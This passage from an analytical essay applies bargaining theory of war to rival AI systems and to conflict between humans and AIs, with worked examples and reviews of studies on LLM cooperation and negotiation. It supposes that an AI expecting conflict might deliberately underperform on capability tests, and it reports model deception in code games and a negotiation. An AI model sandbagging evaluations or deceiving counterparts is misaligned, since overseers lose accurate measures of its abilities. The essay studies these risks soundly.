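If the damage from war stays the same, higher stakes still leave a bargaining range, but it is a smaller share of what is at stake. Even a slight chance of betrayal would then outweigh the benefit of avoiding war. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse and that one side might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could arrange a deal. It also warns that a lasting settlement would serve whoever held power at the time, so the leaders of major powers could use it to take everyone else's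 property permanently.

### Fighting a small war instead of a large one

In the 2017 exchange, the optimist also suggested that two AIs on the verge of war could agree to fight in 1% of the universe, or to simulate the war, and to treat the result as binding.

Suppose A and B fight over 10 of the 1,000 units, and the fight destroys 2 of them. If the winner gets everything that remains and A still has a 0.7 chance of winning, A expects 0.7 × 998 = 698.6 units and B expects 299.4, compared with 560 and 240 from a full war. The small fight is almost a costless lottery and has the same weakness, because the loser would rather fight the full war unless something prevents it.

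The AIs could avoid this by using the contest to measure their odds rather than to pick a winner. If A won 700 of 1,000 simulated wars, they could divide the units 700 to 300. This division is inside the bargaining range, so it would hold without an enforcer as long as neither AI could gain from a surprise attack and the odds stayed the same.

The simulation would need accurate information about both sides' weapons and plans, which they have reasons to hide. Clifton describes a solution in which A reveals its strength and secret technology only after B commits not to use the knowledge against it. They then hold a lottery that matches A's true odds of winning a war. A small physical war needs less disclosure, but its odds may differ from those of a large one. For instance, a weapon that can destroy a whole planet's power supply might be useless in a fight over 10 units.

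### Why capable systems might still fail

Clifton takes these possibilities seriously but gives three reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. One is competitive pressure early in their development. An AI may need time and resources to build a more transparent successor, and a rival that skips this work could get ahead.

Suppose A expects 560 units from a war now, or 660 from a binding deal in a year. While A prepares for the deal, its chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so a war during that year would be worth 400. A should prepare if the chance that B attacks first is below about 38%. If the chance is higher, A does better by fighting now, even though both sides would prefer the deal.

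AIs may also be able to fight before they can make binding commitments. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war but not to examine a rival's inner workings or design a successor. In that case, Clifton says, they may be little better than humans at solving these problems. The 2017 optimist's argument is about idealized agents, so it is no reason for confidence about this period.

Clifton's third reason would apply even to very advanced systems. The willingness of a whole AI civilization to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations, and even then the rival might struggle to confirm that the information was genuine. Partial progress could also make matters worse, because AIs that become better at making credible commitments may use them for threats as well as for promises.

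### What current models can do

There is now some evidence on whether language models can understand each other's commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names that revealed what the strategies did, and 84% when they scrambled almost every name in the code. Models made more mistakes with strategies that used randomness.

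These figures are higher than the 79% that inspections needed in the hardest example above, but the comparison favors the models because the strategies came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool the model reading them. Newer models are probably better at reading code, but probably also at writing deceptive code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, the copies revised their programs after seeing the opponent's previous one. Models instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, models that simply maximized their own payoff took over. The programs analyzed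 their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the models mainly adjusted to what had already happened, which the loser of a decisive war could not do.

Writing the commitments in ordinary language may make them easier to recognize. In Glass (2026), *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, one player reads the other's written strategy, then either keeps a sum of money or splits it equally. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 determined what each strategy required. Among nine strategies, those that shared with cooperators but kept the money from exploiters did best. The unconditionally generous strategy came eighth. The selfish strategy came last because only the generous one shared with it.

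The judge in this experiment applied every strategy as written, so no player could announce one strategy and follow another. The tournament therefore shows that conditional commitments are beneficial if they are binding, but not that agents can make them binding. Glass is pessimistic about formally verifying code written by an adversary, and recalls an earlier tournament in which programs received each other's source code but the top three played randomly without using it.

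*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models would use enforcement that someone else provided. All six models failed to cooperate in one-shot games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The study then offered them contracts, which imposed payments for certain actions, and mediators, which acted for any player that delegated its decision to them. In the war example, a mediator could keep the peace if both sides delegated and attack on behalf of one side if the other refused. Contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate, ahead of repeated play and reputation. But the experiment's software carried out the contracts and the mediators' decisions, so the models did not have to build an enforcer or deal with the risk that it might betray them.

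Research on agreements between governments deals with physical verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centers can often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification and examines how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. Such inspections could help rivals check how much computing hardware or energy each side holds, but they would reveal much less about what an AI intends to do with its share.

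## If an acceptable split exists, will the two sides reach it?

Even if both sides could keep any promise, they would still have to agree on a split. The true odds of winning and the damage from war determine the bargaining range, but each side bargains on its own estimates of both. In the $100 example, two players who are both sure of victory each demand $80, so they miss splits that would be better for both than fighting.

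Smaller errors can have the same effect. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_B be B's estimate of its own. No split satisfies both if p_A(1 − d) + p_B(1 − d) is more than 1, which simplifies to

(p_A + p_B − 1)(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, bargaining fails only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. If war would destroy only a hundredth, a total just over 101% is enough.

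### How rational rivals can disagree

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon asks how rational leaders could disagree about this. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this strict definition, rational rivals can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. Leaders might also disagree because nationalism makes them overconfident, or because their analysts draw different conclusions from the same complicated facts, but the definition doesn't count either as rational disagreement.

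Suppose A and B have each secretly tested a new weapon that works half the time. If only one side's weapon works, that side wins a war with probability 0.8. Otherwise the odds are even. Suppose both weapons work, but each side knows only its own result. Each then puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. If 1,000 units are at stake and war would destroy a fifth of them (d = 0.2), each side demands at least 520 units, so no split satisfies both. If they shared their test results, each would put its chance at 0.5 and accept anything above 400.

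Even without sharing information, each side should learn something from the other's demand. If A turns down 500 units, B might conclude that A's weapon works and lower its own estimate. Fearon cites Robert Aumann's theorem on "agreeing to disagree", under which rational agents cannot hold different estimates if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. But A might also turn down 500 units if its weapon had failed, to make B think it works. Private information therefore explains a war only if a side also has a reason to hide or misstate it.

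In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused because it expected Japan to accept less. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct Russia's error by praising its own army, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim.

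### Gambling that the other side is weak

B may also risk war knowingly, because a low offer leaves B with more if A turns out to be weak. Suppose B makes a single offer, which A can only accept or reject by fighting. B thinks A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and war would destroy a fifth of the 1,000 units. A knows its own strength, so the least it will accept is 400 units if it is weak and 640 if it is strong.

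| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | A accepts, B keeps 360 | A accepts, B keeps 360 | 360 |
| 400 | A accepts, B keeps 600 | A fights, B expects 160 | 380 |

A bargaining range exists whether A is weak or strong. A's share could be between 400 and 600 if it is weak, or between 640 and 840 if it is strong. But a risk-neutral B offers 400, which a strong A rejects, so war happens half the time. Compared with the safe offer of 640, B gains 20 units on average and A loses 120, because war destroys an average of 100.

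B is more willing to gamble when war would destroy less. The next table keeps the two possible strengths but changes the destruction.

| Fraction that war destroys | B gambles if the chance that A is weak is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 77% |

If war would destroy only 1% of the units, B makes the low offer even when it is 95% sure that A is strong.

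Fearon proves a more general version, in which one side does not know how costly the other would find a war. The uninformed side's best demand carries some risk of war unless its own costs of fighting are too large. War can therefore occur even when both sides agree on the odds of winning, so Blainey was wrong to treat disagreement about strength as necessary for war.

B can't avoid the problem by offering 400 first and raising its offer to 640 if A refuses. If A lost nothing by refusing, a weak A would also refuse and wait for the better offer.

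### Bluffs and costly signals

B could ask A how strong it is, but a weak A gains 240 units if B believes it is strong. Both types of A would therefore claim to be strong, and B would learn nothing. In Fearon's model, claims that take no resources to make affect neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

During the July 1914 crisis, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany also concealed how strongly it supported Austria. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have realized until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more firmly. By then, it was harder for Austria and Germany to back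 down.

A signal is more convincing if the sender loses or risks something by sending it. States build weapons, mobilize troops, sign alliances, support troops abroad or make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But the loss alone may not distinguish a strong side from a weak one, because the weak side may be willing to lose more. Suppose the two sides would split the savings from peace equally if B knew A's strength, giving a strong A 740 units and a weak A 500. If B thought A was weak and offered 500, a strong A would fight and expect 640. A strong A would therefore destroy at most 100 of its own units to convince B, whereas a weak A would destroy up to 240 to pass as strong.

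A risk of war works better as a signal because fighting is worse for a weak A. Suppose A takes a step that starts a war with probability r and otherwise gets A 740 units. A strong A expects 740 − 100r, which is better than 640 for any r below 1. A weak A expects 740 − 340r, which is worse than 500 when r is above about 71%. A strong A can therefore show that it is strong, but only by taking a 71% risk of a war that both sides want to avoid. Fearon notes that costly signals don't generally eliminate the danger of war by miscalculation and may increase it.

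### When secrets come out

A would use fewer resources to prove its strength if B could inspect its forces. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, only A knows which, and B offers more to a stronger A. If the chance is 0.8, A submits to inspection so that B does not treat it as average. B then knows that an A that refuses has a chance of at most 0.7, so an A with a chance of 0.7 submits too. The same reasoning applies at 0.6, so B can conclude that an A that still refuses has a chance of 0.5. Economists call this unraveling. Under the right conditions, it reveals all the private information even though inspection is voluntary.

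B gains when inspections reveal A's strength, but A may not. Suppose war would destroy 30% of the units and A's chance of winning is again either 0.5 or 0.8. Without inspections, B's best choice is the safe offer of 560 units, even though a weak A would have accepted 350. With inspections, B might assume that an A that refuses is weak and offer it 350. A strong A would then submit to inspection and still get 560, while a weak A would lose 210 units. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which a side that reveals the facts gets only the least it would accept. Being able to disclose can leave that side worse off in some equilibria. In another equilibrium of this example, neither type submits and both get 560, so theory alone doesn't predict whether A will reveal its strength.

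*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem for an AI that knows how strong a defender is and can prove it to an attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI has good reason to disclose this, because the attacker will then stay away. The AI therefore can't credibly promise to stay silent, and the attacker can take silence as a sign that the defender is weak. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

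Unraveling can also fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons, such as costly disclosure or doubt about whether a side can disclose at all. It also describes a country that can't prove its strength without showing inspectors a weak point in its defenses.

In the running example, suppose A's weak point is in one of two places. If B made a sneak attack on the right one, B would gain 50 units and A would lose 150, but if B attacked the wrong one, B would lose 80. B won't guess, because guessing would lose it 15 units on average. But if an inspection reveals the place, B will attack it, and a settlement that gives A 740 units will be worth only 590 to A. A strong A would rather refuse the inspection and fight for an expected 640.

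### Disclosure with conditions attached

A would accept the inspection if B could not use what it learned about the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side use a device that reveals that side's secrets and carries out an agreed deal only if the other side's device does the same. Otherwise, the device reveals nothing and punishes the other side.

They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could expect when punished. This includes every efficient outcome, and therefore peace between A and B whatever A's strength. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, which did not include verified disclosure, covered only outcomes in which neither side would gain by lying about itself. It would exclude a deal that gives a weak A 500 units and a strong A 740, because a weak A would claim to be strong. Verified disclosure prevents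 A from lying about its strength.

Devices that recognize only exact copies of themselves are fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also design programs that simulate each other. Each program cooperates only if its simulation shows that the other would too, except that with a small probability ε it cooperates without checking. This exception prevents an endless chain of simulations but makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the largest possible payoff is 1,000 units and ε is 1%, the expected gain from cheating is provably at most about 20 units.

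The harder problem is letting a rival read the program without revealing the secrets. *Conditional Recall* relates this to an observation by the economist Kenneth Arrow that a buyer wants to check information before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after checking it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides' devices allowed. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough, or able to commit reliably enough, to do this, and that independently developed AIs might not understand each other's devices.

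### Commitments that clash

If A commits to fight unless it gets 740 units and B commits to fight unless it gets 400, perfect information about strength would not prevent the clash. Both sides already know that A would win with probability 0.7 and that war would destroy a fifth of the units. But each side has to guess what the other will do, so each commitment can make sense when it is made.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 400 |
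|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 660, B 340 | A 600, B 400 |
| A commits to 740 | A 740, B 260 | War: A 560, B 240 |

A does better by committing if it thinks the chance that B will commit is below two thirds, and B does better by committing if it thinks the chance that A will commit is below three quarters. If each thinks the other has a one-half chance of committing, both commit and they fight. There are two peaceful equilibria, in which one side commits and the other gives way, but each side prefers the one in which it commits. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, A committing with probability three quarters and B with probability two thirds, and they fight half the time.

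Clifton argues that stronger powers of commitment or disclosure don't solve this problem and may make it worse, since agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They might reduce the danger by agreeing on a fallback. For example, A and B could each add a promise to split the savings equally if their commitments clash, which would give A 660 and B 340. But they could disagree about the fallback, since A would prefer one that gives it 740. Clifton therefore suggests a hierarchy in which a clash at one level leads to another round of bargaining at the next.

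### Why humans and AI systems might misjudge each other

Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. One reason is that capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and an AI that is predictable in testing may use surprising strategies elsewhere. A war between humans and AI systems would also have no precedent. The two sides might fight mainly over computer networks, make decisions at very different speeds, and have weapons that affect only one side, such as biological weapons.

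These difficulties need not lead to war, since two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyze data differently. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could be a real agent and would assume that it must obey. If humans put their chance of winning at 100% and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, they would demand 800 of the 1,000 units. The AI would refuse if it thought its own chance was above 25%. Either side might also bluff, and the uncertainty would make a bluff harder to detect.

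By Fearon's strict definition, two sides that draw different conclusions from the same data are not both fully rational. Goldstein assumes that the sides act mostly rationally, so this part of the argument needs a weaker standard than Fearon's. This concedes little, because nobody expects humans to meet the strict standard.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AIs to analyze information as humans do. Better measurement would help if the AI couldn't influence the result. But an AI that expected a conflict might deliberately do badly on tests, for the same reason that states hide their military plans. The tests could then understate its strength when humans most needed an accurate measure.

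### What people do when they could settle

Laboratory experiments can test whether people settle when they can see the bargaining range. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), two players competed for a prize worth 60. Each could spend resources on the contest, and a player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending. In theory, each player spends 15 and expects a net gain of 15, so the contest wastes half the prize, and both players would be better off with any split that gives each more than 15.

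In one version, the first player could offer the second a payment to stay out of the contest, and acceptance was binding. The theory predicts an offer of about 15, which the second player accepts. Actual offers were much closer to an equal split, but the second players rejected about 30% of them. Neither player had private information about its strength, so hidden strength can't explain the rejections. The second players may have thought some offers unfair, as people often do in the ultimatum game, or they may have expected to do well in the contest.

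In another version, the second player could take the payment and compete anyway. A purely self-interested player would always do so, so the first player should offer nothing. But allowing payments still reduced waste, though by less than when the deal was binding. Avoided contests accounted for 39% of the improvement, compared with 87% in the binding version. The rest came from lower spending in the contests that took place. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports that people often kept to the outcome of a conflict-resolution procedure even when nothing bound them to it. These results suggest that agreements between people can sometimes work without an enforcer, but they don't show that resource maximizers would be as restrained.

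Repeated dealings can make people less likely to settle if one side is growing stronger. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war with paid participants. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or choose a costly lottery for the whole resource. The proposer's chance of winning that lottery would later rise, and Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue. Bargaining broke down more often when the game was more likely to continue, as the model predicts, especially among participants with more experience of the game. Tingley reports that McBride and Skaperdas also found this pattern in an independent experiment based on a different model.

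The evidence on bluffing is less favorable to the standard theory, which predicts that words have little effect when the speaker gives up nothing by saying them. In a separate experiment, Tingley and Walter found evidence that threats can matter even then. Real opponents may therefore learn more from words than the fully strategic players in Fearon's model do, or they may be easier to deceive.

### Language models at the bargaining table

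Some of the clearest evidence on AI bargaining comes from a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite. In that study, an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model trained to imitate people. Training an agent to get better terms can therefore make it less likely to reach a deal at all.

Recent experiments use far more capable models, but most of them involve trade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations under private information, using nine models from three providers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller each have a secret price limit, and neither knows whether any price would suit both. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, they should walk away. By contrast, two ordinary resource maximizers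 facing a costly war know that an acceptable split exists and are uncertain only about where it is. Failed sales between models are therefore an imperfect guide to how often such rivals would fight.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much information the bargaining models had. Negotiations between copies of the same model included final offers in 17 of 30 cases with full information, but in only 5 of 30 with coarse information. Demands rose in 13 of those 17 cases and in 2 of those 5. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that more information can make bargaining tougher, perhaps because an agent that knows its counterpart's limit can push closer to it. Less information left room for deception. One negotiation under the least informative condition, between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, included a false claim about costs.
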